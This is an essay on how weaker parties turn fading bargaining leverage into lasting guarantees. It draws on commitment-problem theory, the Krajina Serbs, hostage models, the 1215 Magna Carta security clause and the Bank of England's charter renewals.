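# How weaker parties turn temporary bargaining leverage into durable guarantees

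## Why temporary leverage is hard to turn into lasting protection

People with temporary power over someone else often use it to win promises. Lenders win them from a king who needs money for a war, armed minorities from a new government, workers from an employer who cannot yet replace them, and generals from the civilians about to take over from them. The promises usually run for years, but the power that won them may not last that long. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. A party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise today to keep terms it will then have reason to break. Their research examines why such promises fail and what has occasionally made them hold.

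The Serbs of the Krajina, a long-settled minority inside Croatia, faced this problem in 1990. Croatian nationalists under Franjo Tudjman had won the republic's election that April, and Croatia was moving towards leaving Yugoslavia. By August, as Kalyvas and Sambanis recount in *Understanding Civil War*, the Krajina Serbs were campaigning for autonomy, arguing that if Croatia could leave Yugoslavia, they could leave Croatia. Their bargaining position was strong at the time because Croatia had barely begun to build an army and they could hope for help from Belgrade, but it would weaken with every year of Croatian statehood. Even a sincere promise of minority rights from Zagreb would have depended on what a much stronger Croatian government chose to do later. They tried to break away. The war lasted from 1991 to 1995 and ended with the Krajina Serbs fleeing.

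The University of Chicago lecture slides *Commitment Problems* use the Serbs in Croatia as an illustration, though the case is not purely a commitment problem. According to Caspersen (2003), proposals for the Serbs ranged from limited cultural autonomy to wide territorial self-rule, and the most radical Serb leaders rejected any form of autonomy inside an independent Croatia. They would presumably have refused even a promise of autonomy that they believed.

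### What each side can fall back on

Leverage is what a party can withhold from another, or the harm it can impose, if the two fail to agree. A party's disagreement point is what it ends up with in that case, and leverage disappears when disagreement points move. The Chicago slides show this with an ordinary business deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier can build a plant for one customer at a cost of 30, and that the output is worth 50 to that customer but only 20 to the supplier without the customer. Before building, the supplier can walk away at no loss, so it can insist on a price above 30. Once the plant is built, walking away leaves the supplier with 20, so the customer needs to offer no more than 20. A supplier who expects this does not build, and the two lose the gain of 20 they could have shared.

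De facto power comes from wealth, weapons, indispensability or the ability to act together, whatever the law says. De jure power is assigned by rules and institutions, for example through a vote, a veto or a seat. A party that expects its de facto power to fade has a reason to convert it into de jure power while it can. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) describes outgoing autocrats this way. As the threat of a coup recedes, former elites have to rely on legal protections to rebuild their strength. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model the extension of the vote similarly, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024). In their model, an elite extends the vote to make future redistribution believable to people who could revolt now. The conversion may not work, because a veto is also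 a promise, and a strong enough party can ignore it.

### A promise of 50 that is worth 10

A weaker party bargains with a stronger one over two years. This year the weaker party can do enough damage, by striking, rebelling or withholding something, that the stronger would pay it 50 to avoid the harm. Next year the stronger would pay only 10 to avoid the same threat. The weaker party asks for 50 in each year, and the stronger agrees.

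In the second year, the stronger party can lose at most 10 by refusing to pay the promised 50, so it pays only 10. It is no greedier than before, and it may have been sincere when it agreed. Both sides could have worked out at the time that the promise of 100 over two years was worth only 60, with 50 paid in the first year and 10 in the second.

A guarantee holds while the stronger party would lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose the stronger party promises to pay 50 but can break its word and pay only 10. Breaking the promise gains it 40, so a penalty of 30 will not protect the payment. A modest penalty can protect a more modest promise, however. The same penalty of 30 would protect a payment of 35, because the gain from breaking that promise is only 25. A weaker party that asks for too much can therefore end up with 10 when it could have had 35.

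A harder requirement is that the cost of breaking the agreement must not shrink as power shifts. Suppose the weaker party's threat is about to lose four-fifths of its force, after which the stronger party would gain 40 by defaulting. A penalty of 45 this year looks sufficient, but if the weaker party has to inflict it by the same means that made its threat credible, the penalty may weaken just as much and be worth only 9 when it is needed. Even a penalty that stays at 45 can fail later, because the gain from defaulting rises to 50 once the old threat is worth nothing. A guarantee that outlasts the leverage therefore needs a cost of breaking that does not depend on the weaker party's fading strength.

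### Why a declining party may prefer to fight now

War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He argued that rational leaders fail to reach it either because they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff, or because they cannot commit themselves to the deal.

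Fearon's model of the commitment problem has two states dividing something of value in every period, with one of them about to become stronger. Write p₁ for the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ for its higher chance from the next period on, c for what a war costs the declining state, and δ for the weight (less than 1) that each side gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Even if the rising state hands over everything in the first period, the declining state does better by attacking at once whenever

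δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In an invented example, full control is worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so permanent control is worth 10. The rising state's chance of victory is about to go from 40 to 70 percent, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 2. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus 2, or 4. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period. After that, the rising state will increase its demands until the declining state barely prefers peace, leaving it a tenth of the stakes in each later period and a discounted total of at most 1.9.

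In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack although both sides judge each other's strength and motives correctly. In his words, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon partly explains the German leadership's worries in 1914 this way. Russia was growing stronger, and its leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon argues that this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

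His other example, Finland in 1939, is closer to the situation of a small party facing a large one. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The islands mattered less than what Stalin could demand once he had them. A concession can itself shift the balance of power, and every later promise then depends on the side that gained.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism runs through preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory, and also appears in existing models of coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could each secure by force. In the earlier example, suppose that the stronger party has 60 to share in each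 of the two years and cannot borrow. By carrying out its threat now, the weaker party could lock in 50 a year, or 100 in total, and the damage would leave the stronger party with 10. The two sides could therefore secure 110 of the available 120 by force, which leaves a surplus of 10. By next year, however, the stronger party will be able to keep 50 for itself, up from 10, and this shift of 40 exceeds the surplus. The most it can credibly offer in peace is all 60 this year and 10 next year. Because that total of 70 is less than the 100 the weaker party can secure by force, the weaker party fights.

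The two parties would settle if the stronger one could raise a little more than 90 today, because money already paid does not depend on anyone's later goodwill (provided the recipient can hold on to it). Fearon mentions another way to settle, in which the rising side gives away some of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as a way of removing their reason to attack.

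### Fearon's doubts about power-sharing

In a 1998 chapter, Fearon applied the same reasoning to minorities inside a state. Albertus and Menaldo report his bleak conclusion that a minority that expects its power to wane does better to fight for autonomy now than to accept a constitution that shares power among ethnic groups, because the constitution cannot credibly bind the majority indefinitely. The majority will control the army, the police and the courts that are supposed to restrain it.

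Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, considers a government that is temporarily weak, for example after an economic crash or the death of a dictator. The government is willing to offer a rebellious region autonomy, but the rebels know that it will recover and will then probably go back on the deal. In the model, both sides can therefore fight on for years with little hope of victory, even though there are deals that each would prefer. Bluffing is a poor explanation for such long wars, because after a few years of combat each side knows quite well what the other can do.

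Evidence on how civil wars end fits the theory fairly well. Barbara Walter found in a 1997 article that negotiation settled 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars. Talks to end civil wars always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Outside powers may volunteer for the wars that are easiest to settle, which would make their guarantees look more effective than they are.

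Albertus and Menaldo note that Fearon conceded that some arrangement might in theory make power-sharing credible, if it limited the majority's ability to exploit its greater de facto power. In *Credible power-sharing agreements*, Leonard Wantchekon used the cases of South Africa and Lebanon to argue that an agreement is credible only if former enemies restructure the state's coercive institutions. That seems right, if incomplete, because a share of cabinet posts does little to protect a group if the danger is that its rival will command all the armed force.

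### Where a cost of breaking can come from

The most direct way to secure a promise is to have the promiser put up an asset that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. The economist Oliver Williamson called such assets hostages in his work on contracts, though they are normally property rather than people. A deposit binds the stronger party only as long as it is held where that party cannot take it back.

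A seat or a veto instead makes the beneficiary's consent part of the procedure for changing the terms. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary law, and requiring the protected party's consent is one way to entrench it. Strong parties sometimes want to be bound like this. Roger Myerson, in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem*, models a leader who is tempted not to honour costly debts to the supporters who put him in power. Supporters foresee this, so an absolute leader can recruit only limited support, and he does better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down. The court protects them as long as its members can still act together against him.

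Outside enforcers can supply force that the beneficiary lacks, but the beneficiary then depends on them. According to the Chicago slides, civil wars increased because ethnic minorities lost a guarantor of their settlements when the Soviet Union fell. A guarantor has its own interests, and these can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the people it protects.

A weaker party is perhaps in the most comfortable position when the stronger party keeps needing it. If the stronger party must come back every year for another loan, harvest or season's work, cheating this year spoils next year's bargain. The leverage lasts until the stronger party finds a substitute.

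The last deterrent to breaking a guarantee comes from the rules that strong parties rely on among themselves. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, argues that since the 1950s the major powers have kept a tacit bargain not to change borders between states by force, because each expects that if it did so, others might follow, to its own loss. This gives small states some safety even though they cannot punish anyone. In domestic law, Albertus and Menaldo argue similarly that a democratic government that ignores a clause protecting former rulers raises the fear that it will ignore other laws too, and may provoke groups that care nothing for the former rulers. Because this deterrent does not depend on the beneficiary's strength, it ought to be the most durable. But it covers only breaches that the strong recognise as breaches of their own rule, and they have good reason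 to look for an exception that leaves the rule intact.

### How to tell whether a guarantee worked

Most promises to weaker parties are never seriously tested, so the fact that one was kept proves little. A historical case is informative when the weaker party had lost the leverage that won the guarantee, the stronger party had a motive to break its word, and the record shows what it then did. If the weaker party could still strike, secede or call in the army, its own power may explain why the promise was kept. If the stronger party had nothing to gain from a breach, the gain of 40 in the example is really 0, and even a weak guarantee would have held.

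Counting successes can also mislead, because governments choose whom to make promises to. Julian Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, found strong evidence that governments share power strategically, taking into account how threatening a group is. A long list of kept guarantees could therefore reflect governments' careful choice of recipients. Examining a single case closely, including who could have broken the terms and what they would have lost by doing so, avoids some of this problem.

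Some guarantees also carry a sunset clause, which ends the protection on a fixed date. The stronger party can honour such a guarantee fully and owe nothing after that date. For a party that will remain weak permanently, the guarantee only delays the loss of protection, though the delay may still be worth having.

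## Hostages and pledges: the English barons' security clause of 1215

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, examined how hostages, by which he meant forfeitable assets, support trade between firms. He thought that firms often had to secure their bargains themselves because, contrary to what most lawyers and economists of the time assumed, they could not rely on courts to enforce contracts cheaply and with a good grasp of the facts. Subjects who bargain with a king are in a worse position, because the king controls the courts.

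### A buyer who may cancel

In Williamson's version of the model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), a buyer places an order now and decides later whether to take delivery. The seller can use general-purpose equipment, which is expensive to run but can do other work if the buyer cancels. Or it can use specialised equipment, which is cheaper overall but requires an investment that the seller cannot recover. Many sellers compete for the order, so the winner only breaks even on average.

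Suppose the goods could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. A seller with specialised equipment sinks 10 in advance and spends another 20 if the buyer still wants the goods. If the buyer can cancel for free, the seller has to recover its 10 from the orders that go through, so it charges about 35.5. The buyer then cancels whenever the goods turn out to be worth less than that. If they are worth 30, for example, it cancels even though making them would cost only 20 more, and a gain of 10 is lost.

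Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage of 10, which the seller keeps if the buyer cancels. The seller recovers its investment either way, so it can lower the price to 30. Since cancelling costs the buyer 10, the buyer now takes delivery whenever the goods are worth more than 20, which is exactly when they are worth making. The hostage makes the buyer bear the loss that cancelling would otherwise impose on the seller. The buyer also gains from offering it, because its average profit rises from about 20.8 to 22.

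For this result, Williamson requires the hostage to equal the seller's unrecoverable investment and the seller to value it in full. With a smaller hostage, the buyer still cancels too often, and with a larger one, too rarely. With a hostage of 20, for example, the buyer would accept goods worth as little as 9 that cost 20 to make.

### Precious to the giver, useless to the holder

Cash is a flawed hostage, even though both sides value it equally, because a seller that can keep it on cancellation has a reason to provoke a cancellation. Williamson describes sellers who stick to the letter of a contract while withholding information or help until the buyer gives up. A seller may also claim to have invested 10 when it has invested much less, and then seize the deposit on a technicality.

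One remedy is to choose a hostage that is precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage would do better to send the ugly one, because the other king will be less tempted to keep her. Williamson limits this advice to hostages that serve only to show that the giver is a good risk. A seller who stands to lose money also wants compensation. If the buyer in the example forfeits its 10 but the seller receives nothing, the seller has to charge about 33, and the buyer's average profit falls to 19.7, less than it would make with no hostage.

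A hostage that compensates its holder also gives the holder a reason to keep it. Williamson suggests calling in an arbitrator or having each side expose assets to the other. The second arrangement resembles the "hostage game" later described between South Africa's provinces and its central government.

### When people post hostages voluntarily

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) surveys research on why people would volunteer a hostage. In the basic model, one person decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Like any other penalty, a hostage secures the promise if losing it would hurt the giver more than breaking their word would benefit them. Williamson instead matches the hostage to the seller's loss, because he wants the buyer to cancel when the goods are not worth making. Someone who wants a promise kept in all circumstances has to base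 the hostage's value on the gain from breaking it.

Raub distinguishes this effect on incentives from two others, compensation and signalling. Suppose an employer pays to train a worker who might then leave. The worker can agree to repay some of the cost if they leave early, which discourages them from leaving and compensates the employer if they do. Or the worker can buy a house near the job. The employer gets nothing from the house if the worker leaves, but the purchase is a signal, since buying near the job would be more costly for someone who expected an offer from another city. In the experiments Raub cites, compensation had a strong effect on whether people trusted each other.

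He also finds a limit on how valuable a hostage can be. If the giver could lose the hostage through bad luck despite keeping their word, they will refuse to risk one that is too valuable.

Raub quotes an example from Thomas Schelling that comes closer to the problem of fading leverage. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but the prisoner could then go to the police. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The prisoner cannot take back the secret, so the kidnapper keeps some leverage after releasing him.

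### Borrowing from raiders

A weak party can also protect itself by getting the strong party to hand over something first. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied villages in the interior of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, came to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly, while the villagers had to stay. Taking the goods by force was often cheaper for a caravan than buying them.

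According to Leeson, villagers responded by keeping little in stock and trading on credit. The caravan handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and the villagers gathered rubber or hunted elephants afterwards. A raid on a village with empty stores would barely pay for the journey. Suppose a caravan can earn 60 by staying at home, 40 by raiding and 100 by trading on credit, but has to wait for the 100. It will trade if it values a later payment at more than 60 percent of an immediate one.

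The debt also gave the caravan a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans, since only the villagers could produce what they owed. The villagers took their time repaying, sometimes years. But they were still at risk if they could not pay. When one chief defaulted, a trader seized ten men and ten goats.

Credit worked less well where a village's wealth consisted of livestock and slaves, which the villagers could not leave ungathered. Leeson argues that these villages charged visiting traders tribute, which partly made up for their losses to raiders. His evidence comes from the reports of about twenty European travellers, who seldom mention credit before 1850 but often do later, as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves in the trade. That timing fits his explanation, but it also fits a more ordinary one, that merchants commonly pay in advance for goods that take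 months to gather. Whatever the villagers intended, caravans had something to lose by attacking people who still owed them debts.

### The king's castles as security

King John took large numbers of hostages from his own subjects throughout his reign, according to the Magna Carta Project, which publishes a translation of the charter with commentary. He had some thirty Welsh hostages hanged in 1212, and after a plot against his life that year he extended hostage-taking across the kingdom. The hostages secured his subjects' obedience, but his subjects had nothing comparable to secure his promises to them.

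John had lost Normandy to the king of France in 1204 and needed money to win it back. According to the Magna Carta Project's *Historical Introduction*, his income from 1207 to 1212 averaged about £49,000 a year, double what his father and brother had raised. He charged barons exorbitant sums to inherit their estates and took huge fines from widows who did not want to remarry. Defeat in France in July 1214 ended his hopes of recovering Normandy and left him vulnerable at home. In May 1215 rebel barons renounced their allegiance and took London, and on 15 June, at Runnymede, John issued the charter later known as Magna Carta.

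The rebels' leverage was greatest while they were armed, assembled and holding London. Once they went home, John could deal with them one at a time. Clause 61, the security clause, was supposed to prevent this. The barons were to choose twenty-five from among themselves to make sure the king kept the charter. If he or his officials broke it, the complaint went to four of the twenty-five, who would ask John to put it right. If he had not done so within forty days, all twenty-five, together with "the commune of the whole land", could seize his castles, lands and possessions until they judged that he had put it right. They were to spare John, the queen and their children, and to obey him again afterwards. John gave everyone permission to swear obedience to the twenty-five and promised to compel those who were unwilling. He also promised not to ask anyone to revoke the charter.

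The castles resemble Williamson's hostage because John stood to lose them if he broke his word. But instead of handing them over, he gave the barons permission to seize them. The barons needed an army to do that, and theirs would not stay together, so the penalty for breaking the charter would weaken as they did. A draft of the clause that survives in chronicles would have gone a little further by making the constables of four royal castles swear to obey the twenty-five barons.

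London was closer to a real deposit. In *Magna Carta and Peace*, the historian Nicholas Vincent describes a separate treaty under which the barons kept the city and the archbishop of Canterbury held the Tower until 15 August. John would still receive the city's rents but could not station troops there. He would get London back if he had restored everything he owed by that date. Otherwise, the barons and the archbishop would keep it until he did.

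But a majority of the twenty-five decided what the king owed. The barons who held the pledge therefore also judged whether he had defaulted, which is the arrangement Williamson warns against, and many of them had claims of their own. The drafters addressed this problem in clause 55, on unjust fines, which required any of the twenty-five with a similar case to stand aside, but clause 52, on confiscated lands and castles, had no such rule. William de Mowbray, one of the twenty-five, claimed York Castle by citing an inquest that, in the Magna Carta Project's judgement, almost certainly never took place.

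John could therefore lose his castles even if he kept the charter. In Raub's model, people in that position refuse to pledge anything very valuable, but John had not pledged his castles voluntarily. Vincent calls the settlement a forced contract, which bound the king rigidly and the barons hardly at all. Because John agreed under duress, the barons could not infer from his agreement whether he meant to keep his word.

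### Eleven weeks of peace

The barons renewed their homage on 19 June, and John began returning hostages and land, though not everything. The twenty-five ordered him to surrender Knaresborough Castle, which he held as the pledge for a huge unpaid fine, but the claimant still could not recover it.

John also turned to Pope Innocent III, to whom he had surrendered England in 1213 and from whom he had received it back as a vassal. On 24 August the Pope annulled the charter, saying that the barons had extorted it by "violence and fear". He also complained that by taking up arms they had made themselves judges and enforcers in their own case.

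The annulment came too late to cause the breakdown. Vincent (2015), in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215*, estimates that the Pope's letter annulling the charter would have reached England shortly after 20 September. By 5 September royal letters already described the country as at war. That same day, at Dover, papal commissioners published a separate sentence excommunicating the rebels, which the Pope had issued on 7 July, before he knew of the meeting at Runnymede. By the time the annulment was public, the king, the Church and the barons had all abandoned the charter.

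The cost of enforcement explains a good deal of this failure. Suppose that keeping a disputed castle was worth 5 to John and that a campaign to take it would cost the barons 40. They might fight anyway to discourage further breaches, but considering that castle alone, they would do better to let him keep it. John could then break the charter a little at a time. A seller gains by keeping a defaulting buyer's deposit, but the barons could punish John only at great expense, and perhaps at the risk of losing everything.

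London complicates this explanation, because the barons already held the city without having to fight for it. A pledge like London works only if the giver expects to get it back by behaving well. John had little reason to expect that while twenty-five of his opponents decided what he owed, and little gave them confidence that he would keep the charter once he had the city back. Even if seizing castles had been easy, the settlement would probably have collapsed over who should judge whether John had met his obligations.

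### A charter without its security clause

The rebels invited Prince Louis of France to take the throne, and John died in October 1216, leaving a nine-year-old heir, Henry III. Louis held more than half the kingdom. Henry's ministers reissued the charter in the boy's name, without the security clause. This deprived the rebels of much of their cause without weakening royal control of the castles. The ministers won the war and issued the charter again in 1217, even though the rebels had been defeated, because a government headed by a child still needed the barons' support.

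In 1225 Henry issued the charter again, freely and in return for a tax. The Magna Carta Project regards this as arguably the most important moment in the charter's history. From then on, Henry had to keep the charter if he wanted money from the barons and knights who met in parliaments. His son Edward I confirmed it in 1297 and 1300.

Later kings kept some of the charter's central promises. The Magna Carta Project reports that John's successors did not try to raise money through massive fines. Henry's first ministers still took hostages, but the practice soon lapsed and kings very rarely revived it. Other promises disappeared or shrank. The reissues omitted the right to leave the kingdom freely, and royal officials went on taking horses and carts. The charter that lasted restricted the king less than the one John had issued, so he had less to gain by breaking it. Taxes granted by consent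 reduced that gain further, because they left the king with less need to extort money.

Taxpayers could also punish a king much more easily than the twenty-five could. Refusing a tax saved them money, while besieging a castle would have cost them a great deal. They did not have to prove that he had broken a particular clause or agree on who should hold his property. Because the king would have to ask again, they did not need to settle every grievance at once. In this they were like the west African villagers, whose safety depended on a stronger party still having something to collect from them.

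The Church also protected the charter. In 1225 the archbishop and bishops pronounced excommunication on anyone who broke it, including the king, and the effect of that threat is hard to separate from the effect of money. The king's recurring need for taxes seems to have kept the charter in force, but it did not keep the peace or make him govern as his subjects wanted. Between 1258 and 1265 Simon de Montfort led a revolution against Henry with far more radical demands.

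The charter therefore outlived the leverage that had produced it, the rebel army and the occupation of London, largely because its beneficiaries gained another kind of leverage. A guarantee that held without any leverage would have been stronger. The new leverage depended on the king having no better source of money, and John had shown how much a king might find elsewhere when he took £100,000 from the exiled bishops' lands and repaid less than half. Lenders to a government that keeps borrowing similarly have leverage only while it needs their money.

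## Creditors inside the state: the Bank of England from 1694

By 1694 England had been at war with France for five years, and the government had already spent the £1 million it had raised through a long-term loan the year before. Lenders wanted more than another promise of repayment, because James I and Charles I had left forced loans unpaid for years and Charles II had suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672. Parliament therefore offered subscribers to a new £1.2 million loan 8 percent a year and shares in a new corporation, the Bank of England, which could take deposits, lend and issue banknotes. Lenders subscribed a third of the money on the first day and the rest within a fortnight, faster than the government had expected.

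The Bank's founding statute, *An Act for granting to theire Majesties severall Rates and Duties* (British History Online edition), imposed duties on shipping and on beer, ale and other liquors. It reserved £100,000 a year from them for the Bank, enough to cover the interest and a £4,000 management fee. Officials had to keep the proceeds of these duties apart from the Crown's other income and pay them into the Exchequer every Wednesday. An official who diverted any of the money lost his post, could never hold another, and owed the full amount to anyone who sued him for it. If the duties brought in too little, the Treasury had to make up the difference from other revenue without waiting for a royal order.

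These rules dealt with the old danger that a king short of money would tell his officials to spend it on something else. They gave no protection against Parliament, which had written the rules and could change them.

The Bank could not demand its £1.2 million back. A shareholder who needed cash had to sell to another investor, so the government kept the money no matter how many of the original lenders wanted to sell.

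### One lender instead of many

A government can often default on one lender and keep borrowing from the others. *Central Banks at War* (Poast 2015) explains why, using an argument by the political scientist Barry Weingast. Suppose a government takes equal loans from ten lenders, borrowing until another loan would not be worth the interest. After interest, the most useful loan is worth 9 to the government, the next 8, and so on down to the tenth, which is worth nothing. If the government defaults on one lender and only that lender stops lending, it gives up just the least useful loan and so loses nothing. The other nine could join a boycott, but they would lose good business, and the government can offer them better terms for staying. If all ten lend through a single bank and the bank stops lending, the government loses the full 45.

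Poast found that governments with a central bank borrowed more cheaply in London between 1816 and 1914, particularly in wartime. In its early decades, though, the Bank of England was only one of the government's lenders. In 1721 the Bank and two other chartered companies held a little over half of the government's £62 million long-term debt, and other investors held the rest.

The Bank's hold on the government came to depend as much on services as on loans. *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state* (O'Brien and Palma, 2020) reports that the Bank supplied the army and navy with ready cash while taxes and loans were still coming in, and that it managed nearly all of the long-term public debt after the middle of the eighteenth century. By then, a government that broke with the Bank would have had to find someone else to pay its other creditors.

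### Could Parliament tie its own hands?

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the best-known account of why lenders trusted this arrangement. After the revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose. North and Weingast describe the Bank as an additional, private constraint. Government loans passed through the Bank, which would have had to stop payments if the government had not paid it interest. A government that defaulted on its old loans would therefore have had trouble drawing on its new ones.

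North and Weingast argue that too many people had to agree for Parliament to take the king's place and start cheating lenders itself. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it, while judges whom the king could no longer dismiss at will enforced the contracts. The merchants behind the Whig party also wanted a government that left their business alone. As evidence that lenders were reassured, North and Weingast point to government debt, which grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

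The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply with the same main title, show that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and at times rose. If the revolution made repayment more secure, investors were slow to lend on better terms.

In *Paying for Privilege*, Broz and Grossman (2003) raise the more basic objection that North and Weingast treat the Bank as permanent when its charter was explicitly temporary. At any time after 1 August 1705, Parliament could give twelve months' notice and repay the £1.2 million with any arrears, after which the corporation would "absolutely cease and determine". Parliament did not even have to wait until then, because judges could punish an official for disobeying the Act of 1694 but had no power to stop Parliament from replacing it.

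The notice clause put the Bank's business at risk but not the lenders' capital, because Parliament had to repay the loan before it could dissolve the Bank. This distinction mattered more as the business grew, since a shareholder who got back the original loan would still have lost a share in the country's most privileged bank.

Dissolving the Bank would also have been expensive for the government. Broz and Grossman point out that it would have had to find the money to repay the loan and would have lost a ready source of new ones. If it had then tried to found a replacement, investors would have charged more for the risk that the government would dissolve that bank too.

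### What the Bank bought in 1697 and 1708

The Bank's first charter gave it little protection from rivals. In 1695 Parliament chartered the Land Bank, which was also supposed to lend to the government. The Land Bank failed to raise its capital and never opened, but nothing in the 1694 Act would have prevented another attempt.

In 1697, while the war was still going on, the Bank negotiated a new charter. It took in about £1 million of new subscriptions, four-fifths of it in tallies, which were government IOUs then trading 40 percent below face value. An investor could buy £80 of tallies for £48, add £20 in the Bank's own notes and receive £100 of stock. The government got rid of short-term debts that were damaging its credit. In return, Parliament promised to establish no other bank while the Bank of England lasted, exempted the profits on its stock from tax, and moved the earliest date for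 dissolving it from 1705 to 1710.

The promise covered only banks created by Act of Parliament, so private firms could still compete. The Bank closed most of that gap in 1708, during the next war with France, when it lent the government £400,000 free of interest and doubled its own capital. Parliament then barred any group of more than six people from carrying on a banking business in England. Banks raised most of their funds by issuing notes, and a partnership of six could not issue nearly as many as the Bank. The Bank was now safe from dissolution until 1732, nineteen years after the war ended.

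The Bank had the most to offer in wartime, and it used that temporary leverage to secure protection that would last well into peacetime. It did the same in 1713, when its existing charter still had nineteen years to run.

Anson and Capie (2022), in *The Bank of England's profits across 300 years*, add some of the costs to the terms that Broz and Grossman list:

| Renewal | Safe from dissolution until | What the government got | What the Bank got |
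| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1697 | 1710 | About £1 million of tallies and Bank notes turned into Bank stock | No other bank by Act of Parliament |
| 1708 | 1732 | £400,000 free of interest | No banking by groups of more than six |
| 1713 | 1742 | Help circulating £1.2 million of short-term bills | Privileges repeated |
| 1742 | 1764 | £1.6 million free of interest | Privileges repeated |
| 1764 | 1786 | A payment of £110,000 and £1 million at 3 percent | Privileges repeated |
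| 1781 | 1812 | £2 million at 3 percent for three years | Privileges repeated |
| 1800 | 1833 | £3 million free of interest for six years | Privileges repeated |
| 1833 | 1855 | £120,000 a year | Charter extended, but with new competitors in London |
| 1844 | 1855 | £180,000 a year | Monopoly of note issue confirmed |

From 1713 to 1800 the Bank mostly paid to keep what it already had. The payments were substantial but not ruinous. Anson and Capie estimate that the interest-free loan of 1742 cost it £80,000 a year in lost income, when its annual profits were around £500,000, and the £110,000 it paid in 1764 was about a quarter of that year's profits.

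The government might have asked for more if it had known what those profits were. The Bank kept its accounts secret from ministers and from its own shareholders until 1971. In the 1781 debate on renewal, the MP George Savile compared the charter to a public estate and complained that Lord North, the prime minister, was selling it for a small fraction of its value. The old charter had five years left, and Savile argued that the government would get a better price if it waited for the American war to end. North wanted the money to pay off expensive navy debts, and the Commons backed him by 109 votes to 30.

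### The timing of the nine renewals

Broz and Grossman used these irregular dates to work out what led governments to renew the charter. For each of the 151 years from 1694 to 1844, they used a survival model to estimate how likely a new charter was to replace the existing one, given how long that one had already lasted. The model related the chance of renewal to the government's budget balance and to recent changes in the price of Bank shares.

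Larger deficits made renewal more likely. Each extra percentage point of deficit, as a share of revenue plus spending, raised the chance by about 7 percent. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years, and the budget balance in those years was about 10 points worse than the average for the whole period. Broz and Grossman say this raised the likelihood of renewal by 50 percent, but they seem to have misread their own ratio of 0.497. It means renewal was half as likely at the average balance as at the wartime one, so the deficits of a typical war year about doubled the chance.

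A 1 percent rise in the share price over the previous year was also associated with a 13 percent higher chance of renewal. Broz and Grossman conclude that governments watched the share price for signs that the monopoly had become more valuable, and then sought a larger part of the gains. That is plausible, since MPs cited share prices in debates. But investors who heard that a renewal was coming would also have bid up the shares in advance, and annual figures cannot separate the two explanations.

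Nine renewals is a small sample for a statistical study, and the model predicts the 1833 renewal poorly. The result on deficits is still believable because the terms of the bargains support it. Governments went to the Bank when they were short of money, and they usually got a loan.

### The creditors' party

Most members of Parliament were landowners. They paid much of the tax that serviced the debt, and they could have cut their own taxes by defaulting. The many veto points that North and Weingast describe would not have helped the lenders if landowners controlled all of them.

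Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, and only while that party had enough power to protect them. Between 1694 and 1715 the Bank had thirty Whig directors and three Tories. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons. The Whig landowners who voted with them cared about religious toleration, a Protestant succession and war against France, and supported repaying the debt as part of their bargain with the financiers. Party discipline was strong enough to sustain it. More than 85 percent of MPs never voted across party lines, and the Whig majority of 1708 to 1710 raised the tax on land even though most of its members were landowners.

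Stasavage's best evidence comes from 1710, when Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry and the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. The Bank's shares fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. England had been at war since 1702, so the war alone does not explain the sudden change. In a regression covering 1690 to 1730, Stasavage estimates that interest rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did, after allowing for inflation, the amount borrowed and a general downward trend. He has few observations, and the sharp fall in rates after the Whigs returned in 1714–15 coincided with peace.

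Some creditors suffered under the Tories. In 1711 the government forced holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. The Bank's shareholders faced no such forced exchange. In 1712 the queen created twelve Tory peers, which cost the Whigs their majority in the Lords, the last place where they might have blocked a hostile law. A year later the Tory government extended the Bank's charter by ten years.

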